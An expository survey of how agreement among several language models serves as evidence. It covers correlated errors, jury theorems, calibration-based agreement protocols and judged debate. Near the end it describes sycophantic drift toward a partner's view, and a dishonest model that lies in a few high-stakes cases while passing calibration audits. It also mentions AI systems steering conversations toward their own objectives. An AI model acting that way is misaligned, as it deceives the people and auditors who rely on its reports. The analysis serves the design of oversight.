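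Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found this limit on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. With 32 samples from the model Qwen3-235B, the majority was right on 43.3% of the problems, and accuracy had stopped rising at about 8 samples. Four different models, answering once each, reached 70.0%. Stronger models on the panel could explain part of that difference, but distinct models still beat repeated samples by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points when Liu matched the panels for size and for the accuracy of their members.

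Ideal Bayesians with a common prior would agree without any conversation if they all received the same prompt. If different models disagree on the same prompt, they learned different things in training or reasoned differently, and at most one of the conflicting answers is right. When they agree, they may all have found the right answer or all have picked up the same mistake.

If the models receive different inputs, such as statements from different witnesses, we should expect even ideal Bayesians to disagree. Disagreement can then reveal that the evidence conflicts, and matching answers can be strong evidence because they rest on separate sources. Voting still can't produce conclusions that the members could reach only by combining what they know, as with the two agents who each roll a die in private.

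Sources that look separate may also share a flaw, for example when two search results copy the same false report. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models used retrieved evidence to judge how prediction market questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. The models often failed on the same questions, typically because the evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

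### How much is a unanimous answer worth?

Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is correct. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. A unanimous answer is therefore right with probability

0.512/(0.512 + 0.008) = 98.5%.

Now suppose that half the time all three share a single draw, perhaps because they all repeat the same passage from their training text, and that they answer independently the rest of the time. Each model is still right on 80% of questions. But all three are now right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656, and all three are wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104. A unanimous answer is right with probability

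0.656/(0.656 + 0.104) = 86.3%.

Three models that sometimes share a draw all agree on 76% of questions, compared with 52% for three independent models, but they are unanimously wrong thirteen times as often. The odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 when one model gives it, 16 to 1 when two independent models agree on it, and 64 to 1 when three do. When the three models sometimes share a draw, the odds are only 6.3 to 1.

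Adding more models of this kind makes unanimity less convincing. With ten of them, a unanimous answer is right 81.9% of the time, and this falls toward 80% as the panel grows. Ten independent models would rarely all agree, so ten that do have probably shared a draw.

### Condorcet's theorem and its independence condition

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns majorities rather than unanimous answers. If an odd number n of voters are each right with probability p, independently of one another, their majority is right with probability

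Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. For p = 0.8, this gives 94.2% with five voters and 98.0% with nine. If p is above one half, the probability rises with every two voters added and approaches certainty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both of these conclusions controversial and notes that other jury theorems contradict them. Under some of them a small group can be best, and under others even a very large group remains fallible. Models that share a draw half the time show how a large group can remain fallible. However many there are, their majority is right at most 90% of the time, because they share a wrong draw on a tenth of all questions.

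Independence here means that, once we fix the correct answer, one vote does not help predict another. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this requires the state of the world to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the latest common cause is usually evidence that every juror has seen. Models that answer the same prompt are in a similar position. If a document in the prompt is misleading 10% of the time, a panel of any size that always interprets it correctly will still be wrong 10% of the time.

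*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives such a limit for models with correlated errors. It assumes that a hidden, normally distributed score determines whether each model is right, and that any two models' scores have correlation ρ. If each model has accuracy α, the majority's error rate approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

as the panel grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 11.7%. It falls to zero as ρ does, which recovers Condorcet's result. With ρ = 1 it is 20%, the error rate of one model.

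### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. They used data from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions and the other with 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair, they looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. The wrong answers matched 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

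Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. Some of the matching errors probably come from tempting wrong options that would mislead many test-takers, rather than from shared training. Either cause makes agreement less reliable when counting votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

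Other researchers measure the correlation between errors, which is 0 if one model's errors don't help predict another's and 1 if both fail on exactly the same questions. Liu found average correlations of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong, but human forecasters face the same surprises.

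The average correlation ρ can be converted into an effective number of independent votes,

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated ones. Batra and colleagues used this measure for three debating copies of a model. The three models that share a draw half the time have a correlation of 0.5, so they have 1.5 effective votes. As n grows, the measure approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so a panel with a correlation of 0.4 can't have more than 2.5 effective votes.

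Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered 1,000 inference questions from each of three datasets, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. On the first dataset, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

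On the first dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Some items are harder for every judge, but this explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. On the other two datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not help and reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94.

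The judges were scored against a poll of human readers, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items from the first dataset where at least 80% of the readers agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 92% of the time on average, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table compares the study's panels with Kohli's and with one from *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops.

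| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first dataset | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

A panel with fewer effective votes can still give better answers. The mixed panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5% of comparisons. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok had only 1.4, but it was right on 93.3% because its members were stronger.

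Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models also do not determine how often all the models in a panel fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and the errors of the first two are independent. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three fail together on a quarter of questions. If it is wrong exactly when the first two differ, all three never fail together. In both cases, the correlation between the errors of any two models is zero.

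Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but the result suggests that pairwise correlations can understate the risk that all the models fail together.

### Is consensus among related models weak evidence?

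*TRACE* points out that agents can converge without being right, and that language models, even from different companies, learn from overlapping text. It therefore recommends treating a debate's convergence as almost uninformative about the truth unless three conditions hold: the debate brought out new, audited evidence; an outside judge settles the verdict; and the verdict survives irrelevant changes, such as a different speaking order. *TRACE* also treats agreement between repeated samples as weak evidence, because the samples come from nearly identical distributions.

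If models would converge whatever the truth, the fact that they converged is no evidence, but the answer they converged on still can be. When three perfect copies of an adviser who is right 80% of the time give an answer, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1, the same as for one adviser alone. Correlation reduces only the value of the votes after the first.

When different models answer separately, a unanimous answer is often considerably stronger evidence than one model's answer. Liu compared the accuracy of four models' most common answer on all questions with its accuracy on the questions where all four agreed.

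| Test | Most common answer right, all questions | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 36.9% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 45.8% | 70.2% |

In Kohli's panel, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and split verdicts 63.1%. These results contradict *TRACE*'s recommendation if we extend it to models that have not talked to each other. They also show that a simple count of votes would be very misleading. If the judges had been independent and just as accurate, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, not 9.1%. Liu examined the unanimous errors on GPQA and found that the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

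The recommendation fits repeated samples from one model better. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples for each question in a run. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, hardly better than the 52% error rate over all questions. Agreement was more useful for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was wrong on 28% of the questions with high agreement, compared with 42% overall.

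Some of this agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer stayed the same across all orderings for only 35% of the questions. A developer can detect this false consensus by varying the order of the options between samples.

Discussion, the main concern of *TRACE*, can remove the signal that separate votes provide. It did so for Shu's judges, whose remaining errors were all unanimous after discussion. A developer who wants to use agreement as a sign of reliability should therefore record the votes before the models see one another's answers.

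### When should a model defer to a stronger one?

A developer can have a weaker model adopt a stronger model's answer instead of taking a vote. Samet's principle of following the knowledgeable would require this if the two models had the same interests, and if the weaker model knew the stronger model's answer and knew that the stronger model knew everything the weaker one did.

Higher average accuracy does not establish that last condition. If one model is right on 90% of questions and another on 80%, the weaker one might still be right on every question the stronger one gets wrong. It might also have read a document that the stronger one has not. Passing its whole prompt to the stronger model would share the document, but not what the weaker model learned in training. For example, a hospital might have fine-tuned a small model on local records that no general model has seen.

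Deferring can be sensible even when the principle does not apply. Suppose the errors of these two models are independent and they disagree on a yes-or-no question. The stronger one is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.2)/(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%.

The weaker model should defer, but with less confidence than the stronger model's 90% accuracy alone would justify. If the weaker model has read a relevant document that raises its own accuracy on such questions to 95%, the same calculation gives the stronger model only a 32% chance of being right. The weaker model should then keep its answer, even though its average accuracy is lower.

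A router is meant to exploit such differences by choosing a model for each question. Chen estimated how much a perfect router could gain with 15 models. On a mixture of easier tests, the best single model was right on 92.3% of questions, and at least one of the 15 was right on 96.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 85.0% and 97.0%. Some of the extra right answers were probably luck, because if 15 models guessed independently among ten options, at least one would be right 79% of the time.

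Chen then tried four real routers on the easier mixture, and none reliably beat the best single model. One of them, GPT-5-mini, saw each question and a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the best single model every time. So although the best model did not have all the right answers, the routers could not tell from the question when another model would do better.

A second model can also check an answer instead of replacing it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores a model's answer using the probabilities that another model assigns to its text. The method requires the second model's probabilities to be a better guide to correctness than the first model's. For one pair of models whose accuracy differed by one percentage point, the score ranked a right answer above a wrong one 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

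Developers can also be wrong about which model is stronger. Ding simulated a system that passed a question to a more expensive model in the GPT-4.1 family when a cheaper model's samples disagreed. The system answered 30% to 36% of GPQA questions correctly, depending on the threshold. GPT-4.1 mini alone would have answered 40% correctly, and the larger GPT-4.1 alone would have answered 33% correctly.

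## Can calibration replace the theorem's assumptions?

Aumann's proof needs agents who share a prior and update it by Bayes' rule, and we cannot count on language models to do either. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces both assumptions with a condition that a developer can check against records of past cases. The condition is that each party's predictions match the outcomes over a long series, even after we sort the cases by what the other party has just said. Two parties who meet this condition agree quickly in most cases, and their agreed predictions are more accurate than the ones they started with.

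The main example is a doctor working with a predictive model on a new patient each day. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor has met, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The two take turns stating, for instance, the probability of a disease, until two successive figures are within ε of each other. They then learn the truth before moving on to the next patient.

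### Calibration that takes the other party into account

Two forecasters can both be calibrated and still disagree every day. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always says 50%, while the other knows what will happen and says 0% or 100%. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet their forecasts always differ by 50 percentage points. Ordinary calibration doesn't require the first forecaster to take the second's forecasts into account.

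Averaging the two figures would not solve the problem. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) shows that the average of calibrated reports can be biased. Suppose two forecasters each see a private signal that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, their signals match 80% of the time, and the probability of an event is the average of the two signals. A forecaster who sees a 1 should say 90%. When both say 90%, both have seen a 1, so the event is certain, but the average of their reports is still 90%.

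Collina and colleagues' condition, conversation calibration, rules out this kind of deafness. Let pₜ be a party's prediction in round k on day t, and let yₜ be the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For every round k in which the party speaks, and every pair of values v and v′, the condition is

Σ (pₜ − yₜ) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days on which the conversation reached round k, this party said v, and the other party had just said v′. If the doctor says 40% straight after the model has said 70%, the disease must be present in 40% of those cases. The forecaster who always says 50% fails the test, because it always rains after the other one says 100%.

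Shared outcomes now take the place of a common prior. On a single question, two models that report probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 need not change their reports. But if they repeat these figures to each other on many days, at least one of them is not conversation-calibrated, because the event cannot happen on both 70% and 40% of those days.

Conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian updating. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be right on average given the whole conversation and all its private evidence, whereas a conversation-calibrated party only has to be right on average given its own current estimate and the other party's latest one.

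### Enforcing the condition on any model

A developer can add conversation calibration to an existing model without retraining it or looking inside it. The developer divides the other party's possible messages into ranges, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. In the first round, the system reports the model's prediction. In later rounds, it uses a separate small forecasting program for each combination of round and range, and each program learns from the outcomes of the days assigned to it.

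Such a program can stay calibrated even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Collina and colleagues use an algorithm that predicts only evenly spaced values, such as multiples of 1%. For each value, it keeps a running balance of predictions minus outcomes, which is positive if that value has been too high and negative if it has been too low. The algorithm finds two neighbouring values, the lower with a balance of zero or less and the upper with a balance of zero or more, and predicts either one.

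If the event then happens, the algorithm assigns the day to the upper value, whose balance falls. If not, it assigns the day to the lower value, whose balance rises. So every balance stays within 1 of zero. Over T days, changing the predictions by a total of at most 2√T + 1 would make them perfectly calibrated. For 10,000 days, that is at most 201, or an average of about two percentage points a day.

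The drawback of this simplicity is that the forecasting programs don't use the patient's data after the first round, so the model's knowledge of the case affects the conversation only through its opening figure. The method makes the later replies trustworthy on average, but no better informed about the patient.

### Why disagreement cannot last

The proof that conversation-calibrated parties agree follows Aaronson's argument about squared error, with an average over days in place of an average over a prior. Take all the days on which one party said v′ and the other replied v. Write ȳ for the average outcome on those days. Replacing v′ with v reduces the average squared error by

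(v′ − v)(v′ + v − 2ȳ).

Conversation calibration makes ȳ equal to v, so the reduction in average squared error is exactly (v′ − v)². If the model predicts a 70% chance of disease, the doctor replies with 40%, and the disease is present in 40% of such cases, the error falls by (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09.

Now suppose that, after some round, the parties are still more than ε apart on more than a share δ of all days. Each of those days contributes a reduction of more than ε², so the average squared error over all days falls by more than ε²δ. On the other days, it does not rise. The error has to stay between 0 and 1, so on all but a share δ of days, the parties must agree within

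1/(ε²δ)

rounds. If they must come within 20 percentage points of each other on 90% of days, the limit is 250 rounds.

This limit has the same form as Aaronson's and, unlike Nayebi's bounds without a common prior, does not grow with the number of possible states. However, debates between language models usually last a few rounds, and with a tolerance of 20 points, the formula guarantees nothing before round 25. Real conversations may end much sooner, since the limit covers the worst case.

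The squared-error argument also implies that conversation-calibrated parties cannot keep changing their predictions without becoming more accurate, which gives a test for conversation calibration. Collina and colleagues suggest that their framework could help explain why debating language models reach consensus and improve. But Choi and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat during debates, which suggests that their agents were not conversation-calibrated.

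### Exchanging only recommended actions

A doctor may find it easier to recommend a treatment than to state probabilities for ten diagnoses. In a second version of the protocol, the parties exchange only the actions they think best. They share a utility function that scores each action from 0 to 1 given the outcome, and they stop when each expects the other's recommendation to score within ε of the best action. The calibration condition now groups cases by the pair of recommendations, so five treatments give only 25 groups to check in each round.

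Suppose the model recommends surgery and the doctor replies with medication, which the doctor expects to score at least ε higher. Because the doctor's predictions are right on average for this pair of recommendations, the switch really does raise the average score by at least ε. Average utility cannot exceed 1, so on all but a share δ of days, the parties agree after about

1/(εδ)

rounds. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, that is about 50 rounds instead of 250. The bound is lower because changing a prediction by ε reduces squared error by only ε², whereas changing an action gains a full ε of utility. It also does not depend on the number of possible diagnoses. If the parties stated a probability for each of ten diagnoses, the corresponding limit would be 2,500 rounds.

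However, the two values of ε measure different things, and agreeing sooner does not make the answer better. Two parties can agree on an action only because their recommendations omit how unsure each party is.

The protocol extends to more than two parties. One party has to be conversation-calibrated towards each of the others, who need to be calibrated only towards that one. With n parties, the protocol then takes at most 2n/(ε²δ) rounds, where each round is one party's turn to speak.

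### From a long series to a single conversation

The guarantee covers most cases in a long series, but not any particular case. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 patients, as many as 100 conversations may remain unresolved, and these could be the ones about the 100 patients with the rarest disease.

The result carries over to a single conversation if both parties are Bayesians with the same correct prior and each case is an independent draw from that prior. Such a Bayesian is conversation-calibrated in the long run, whoever the other party is. This is because redrawing the outcome from the Bayesian's posterior when the Bayesian speaks would not change how likely any conversation is, and the announced figure would then be the true probability of the redrawn outcome.

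If both parties are Bayesians of this kind, every day's conversation has the same distribution, so what holds for 90% of days holds for the first day with probability 90%. For a single probability, Collina and colleagues obtain a limit of 3/(ε²δ) rounds, or 750 with the same values of ε and δ. But going from most days to the first day requires the same assumptions that calibration was supposed to replace. For language models without a shared, correct prior, the result shows only how often they will agree quickly, and a user with one question cannot tell whether it is among the exceptions.

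### When agreement is as good as pooling the evidence

Conversation calibration makes the agreed predictions better than the initial ones, but they can still be less accurate than the combined evidence allows. For example, the two agents who each hold a random bit and want to know whether the bits differ are perfectly calibrated when they both say 50%, even though the two bits together determine the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examines what more the parties need to do better.

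The first step is to strengthen the condition on each party. The new condition compares the doctor's predictions with a set of prediction rules that use only the doctor's own information, such as all linear formulas in the doctor's measurements. On the days when the doctor predicted 40% after the model predicted 70%, no rule in the set may have a lower squared error than the doctor's 40%. This condition is called no conversation swap regret. It implies conversation calibration if the set includes rules that always give the same figure, and it also prevents a party from ignoring useful private evidence.

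They also require a weak learning condition, which links what the parties could learn separately to what they could learn together. If a rule using both parties' information predicts better than a constant prediction on some collection of cases, then some rule using only one party's information must also do better than the constant on those cases, even if only slightly.

Together, these conditions make the agreed prediction at least as accurate, in the long run, as the best rule in the pooled set. If a pooled rule could improve on the prediction across all the days when both parties settle on, say, 40%, then by the weak learning condition, one party could improve on it alone. That party would have swap regret, which contradicts the first requirement.

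Linear rules satisfy the weak learning condition. A linear rule on the pooled information is the sum of a part that uses Alice's information and a part that uses Bob's. If the sum is positively correlated with the outcome, at least one of the parts is too, and adding a small multiple of that part to a constant prediction improves it.

Conversation can reveal information that a vote or an average of first predictions cannot. For example, let S and N be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees only N, Bob sees only S + N, and they want to predict S. Alice's best first prediction is always 0. Bob's is half of S + N, so it is −1, 0 or 1. When Bob's prediction is 0, no formula that combines the two first predictions can reveal S. But if Alice hears Bob's prediction before predicting again, she can find S by doubling his prediction and subtracting N.

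Alice's information is useless alone but useful alongside Bob's, so this example fails the substitutes condition of Frongillo and colleagues. Collina and colleagues prove that the weak learning condition is strictly weaker than a version of that condition for sets of prediction rules. They also show that the weak learning condition is necessary, because whenever it fails, there is a sequence of cases in which both parties have no swap regret but a pooled rule does better.

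The result also applies to single conversations between Bayesians. Whatever their common prior, their agreed prediction approaches the accuracy of the best linear rule of bounded size on their pooled information. The bound on the gap shrinks only as K^(−1/6), where K is the number of rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds. The best linear rule can also be a low standard, since for the two agents who each hold a random bit, it always predicts 50%.

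Chains of agents face a related limit. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) studies a model by Kearns, Roth and Ryu in which each agent fits a linear prediction from its own data and its predecessors' predictions, then passes on only its prediction. In this version, each agent sees one feature of the case. If each agent hears from just one predecessor and there are at least three features, no finite chain is guaranteed to match the best linear prediction from all the features. With D agents, the remaining error can be of order 1/D, even if a designer who knows the data arranges the chain.

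Two predecessors per agent are enough for a network fixed in advance to match the pooled linear prediction for every distribution of data. The number of agents required grows as the square of the number of features, with a very large constant. The result gives developers who connect models in a pipeline a reason to let later models see more than one earlier prediction.

### Why actions can stall where probabilities do not

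Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, compare exchanging probabilities with exchanging actions, first in an artificial task called chained parity and then in mazes. In the chained-parity task, Alice and Bob must choose "yes" or "no". There are K hidden bits b₁, …, b_K, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the odd-numbered bits and Bob the even-numbered ones. Let Sⱼ be the product of the first j bits. The probability that "yes" is right is

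1/2 + α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α_K S_K,

where the weights αⱼ are positive and add up to less than 1/2. Every product after the first combines bits from both agents, so neither can calculate this probability alone.

With three bits and weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, we can follow the whole conversation. The table shows the cases where the first bit is +1. If it is −1, every probability p becomes 1 − p and every answer is reversed.

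| Bits 2 and 3 | Alice's first probability of "yes" | Bob's reply | Alice's final probability | Answer if they exchange only actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 | yes |
| +1, −1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.75 | yes |
| −1, +1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | yes |
| −1, −1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.65 | yes |

When Alice says 0.70, Bob can infer that her first bit is +1. He combines it with his own bit and replies 0.85 or 0.55, from which Alice can infer his bit. She adds her third bit and reaches the probability that the full evidence supports. This works for any number of bits, provided that different histories always lead to different probabilities. Each message then adds one more bit, and the expected squared error falls by αₖ² in round k.

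If the agents exchange only actions, Alice says "yes" and Bob says "yes" whether his own probability is 0.85 or 0.55, so Alice learns nothing about his bit. Without his bit, she cannot work out the product of all three, so her third bit is useless to her. She says "yes" again, and any further rounds go the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of bits as long as α₁ is greater than α₂.

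In the third row of the table, the better answer given all the evidence is "no", so the decision based on actions alone is the worse one in a quarter of cases. This lowers accuracy only slightly, because in those cases "yes" is right 45% of the time and "no" 55%. Over all cases, the agents would choose correctly 72.5% of the time with probabilities and 70% with actions.

The advantage of probabilities also depends on their precision, as it did for the two agents with slightly biased dice. Here the probabilities encode the bits revealed so far. Shi and colleagues suggest weights that start at 1/4 and halve at each step. With 20 bits, the last weight would be about one in two million, and no real agent states probabilities that precisely.

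They tested the theory with small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on strings of 30 bits. Over five rounds, the error of networks that exchanged probabilities followed the theoretical curve, while the error of networks that exchanged actions stopped falling, as predicted.

### Correcting distorted probabilities

Agents may distort the probabilities they report. Shi and colleagues model two distortions together. If p is the probability an agent should report and p′ is the figure it has just heard, it actually reports

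1/2 + c(p − 1/2) + λ(p′ − 1/2).

A value of c above 1 makes the agent overconfident, and a positive λ pulls its report towards the previous speaker's view, which is a form of sycophancy.

Suppose c = 1 and λ = 0.5. After Alice says 0.70, Bob should say 0.55 in the lower two rows of the table, but he says 0.65. A developer with records of past cases can find that when 0.70 is followed by 0.65, "yes" is right only 55% of the time, and can replace the 0.65 with 0.55. Shi and colleagues do this by training a small corrective model to predict the right action from the agent's raw report and the previous corrected message. With enough data, the correction recovers the exact probability in the chained-parity task for any positive c and any λ.

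### Mazes with half the map missing

Shi and colleagues used six-by-six mazes for a more natural test. Each agent sees a different half of the cells, and together they see the whole maze. The agents talk for up to four rounds, then take one step, and a wrong step ends the attempt.

Transformers trained for this task solved more mazes with each round when they exchanged probabilities, but not when they exchanged actions. When the probabilities were distorted with the formula above, they solved far fewer mazes, and their performance got worse over the rounds. A correction based only on the agent's own report recovered much of the loss from overconfidence. With both distortions present, a correction that also used the previous message restored nearly all of the original performance.

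The researchers then gave the task to four of OpenAI's pretrained language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. They ran each on 30 mazes, with ten attempts per maze. Exchanging the probabilities the models stated worked only slightly better than exchanging actions for GPT-4.1-mini, and about as well or worse for the other three.

The researchers next trained a corrective model on 100 other mazes and applied it to the messages. After four rounds, each of the four models had at least twice the average success it had with the raw probabilities. The corrected probabilities were much closer to conversation calibration, but the language models still did far worse than the specially trained transformers. The correction uses only the stated probabilities, so it cannot add facts about a maze that those probabilities do not reflect.

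Part of the gain had little to do with pooling evidence. The mazes run from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct step is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude rule that replaced any message favouring up or left with equal probabilities for down and right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule worked about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better after several rounds, so it apparently captured more than the direction of the mazes.

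Estimating probabilities from repeated answers gave mixed results. When GPT-4.1-mini answered ten times and sent the share of answers for each move, it did better than with stated probabilities and about as well as with corrected ones. The method did not help GPT-5.4-nano, whose sampled probabilities were highly overconfident except when all ten answers agreed.

Models did worst when they exchanged longer messages. The two smaller models tested this way received each other's full written responses and solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4-nano could solve over 85% of the mazes when given the whole map, so the difficulty was probably in combining partial maps through text. Stronger models might handle such messages better.

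### Where calibration gives no protection

Every method in this section needs outcomes. For the 250-round example, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* requires on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases, or about 16 million before constant factors. The maze experiment needed only 100 training mazes, each providing several moves, but its correction had no comparable guarantee. A hospital that sees a few dozen cases of a disease each year could not establish much about how well two models are calibrated towards each other.

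If the task changes, a correction trained once can become harmful. For example, if the mazes ran from the bottom right to the top left instead, a correction that had learned to suppress steps up and left would suppress the correct answers. The online method of Collina and colleagues keeps learning and works for any sequence of outcomes, but its guarantee holds only on average over the whole series. Predictions of 70% can look perfectly calibrated over 1,000 cases if they are right 90% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second.

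Nobody can check a model's probabilities against an outcome when the question is whether a policy is fair, and the outcome of a forecast for 2100 will come too late to correct next week's answers. A developer could use human judgments as the outcomes, but calibration would then measure how well the models predict those judgments, including any mistakes the judges share.

Finally, these protocols assume that both parties take part honestly. One party's calibration holds whatever the other says, but quick agreement is guaranteed only if both are calibrated. A dishonest party can also pass for a calibrated one. Suppose a model says 90% in 1,000 cases and is honest in 990 of them, where the event happens 90% of the time. In the other ten, it says 90% although it knows that the event will not happen. The event still happens in 89.1% of all the cases, which few audits would distinguish from 90%,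 and the ten lies may be in the cases that matter most.

Collina and colleagues mention the danger that a capable AI system might steer a conversation towards its own objectives, but leave the design of protocols that resist this to future work. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies strategic AI systems. In its model, several AI systems each commit to a rule for answering, and a person chooses how to question them and what to do after hearing their answers.

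## Should debaters arguing before a judge ever agree?

The calibration protocols assume that both parties report honestly. In a judged debate, a developer may instead tell one copy of a model to argue that a number is prime and another to argue that it is not, then reward whichever copy convinces the judge. Even if it were common knowledge between the copies that they give "prime" the same probability, each would still have a reason to argue for its assigned answer.

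Aumann's theorem does not imply that these debaters will converge, because it concerns posteriors, and the debaters' statements are chosen strategically and may not report their posteriors. If a debater would say "prime" whatever it knew, its opponent learns nothing about its posterior from the statement and cannot rule out any states. Samet's result for decisions does not apply either, because opposing debaters do not share interests. A debater has no reason to adopt its opponent's answer, even if the opponent knows more.

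Debaters arguing before a judge never have to agree, but the judge's verdict should converge on the correct answer. An agreement theorem assumes that both agents reason well and shows that their posteriors match, whether or not they are accurate. A guarantee for debate typically assumes that one debater plays well and shows that the judge will probably reach the correct answer, whatever the other debater does.

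### Optimal play before a limited judge

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues let each agent choose its answer, and both may choose the same one. They hoped that training would lead both agents to tell the truth as convincingly as they could, because a liar would lose to an opponent who exposed the lie. The debaters might then agree, but only because honesty is the winning strategy. This hope depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

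A debater who changes their answer during the debate loses. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she should have lost, because Bob's suggestion of Bali was enough to refute hers of Alaska. The rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, short enough for a person to follow.

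A short debate can settle a large question, such as how many primes there are below one million. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499, which is one too many. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

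Irving and colleagues prove a general version for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. For any such problem, some judge with polynomial computing time reaches the right answer when the debaters play optimally. The main assumption is optimal play, which requires Bob to know which half of the range contains the error. In harder problems, working this out could take him exponentially long. The theorem also lets us choose the judge, whereas people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

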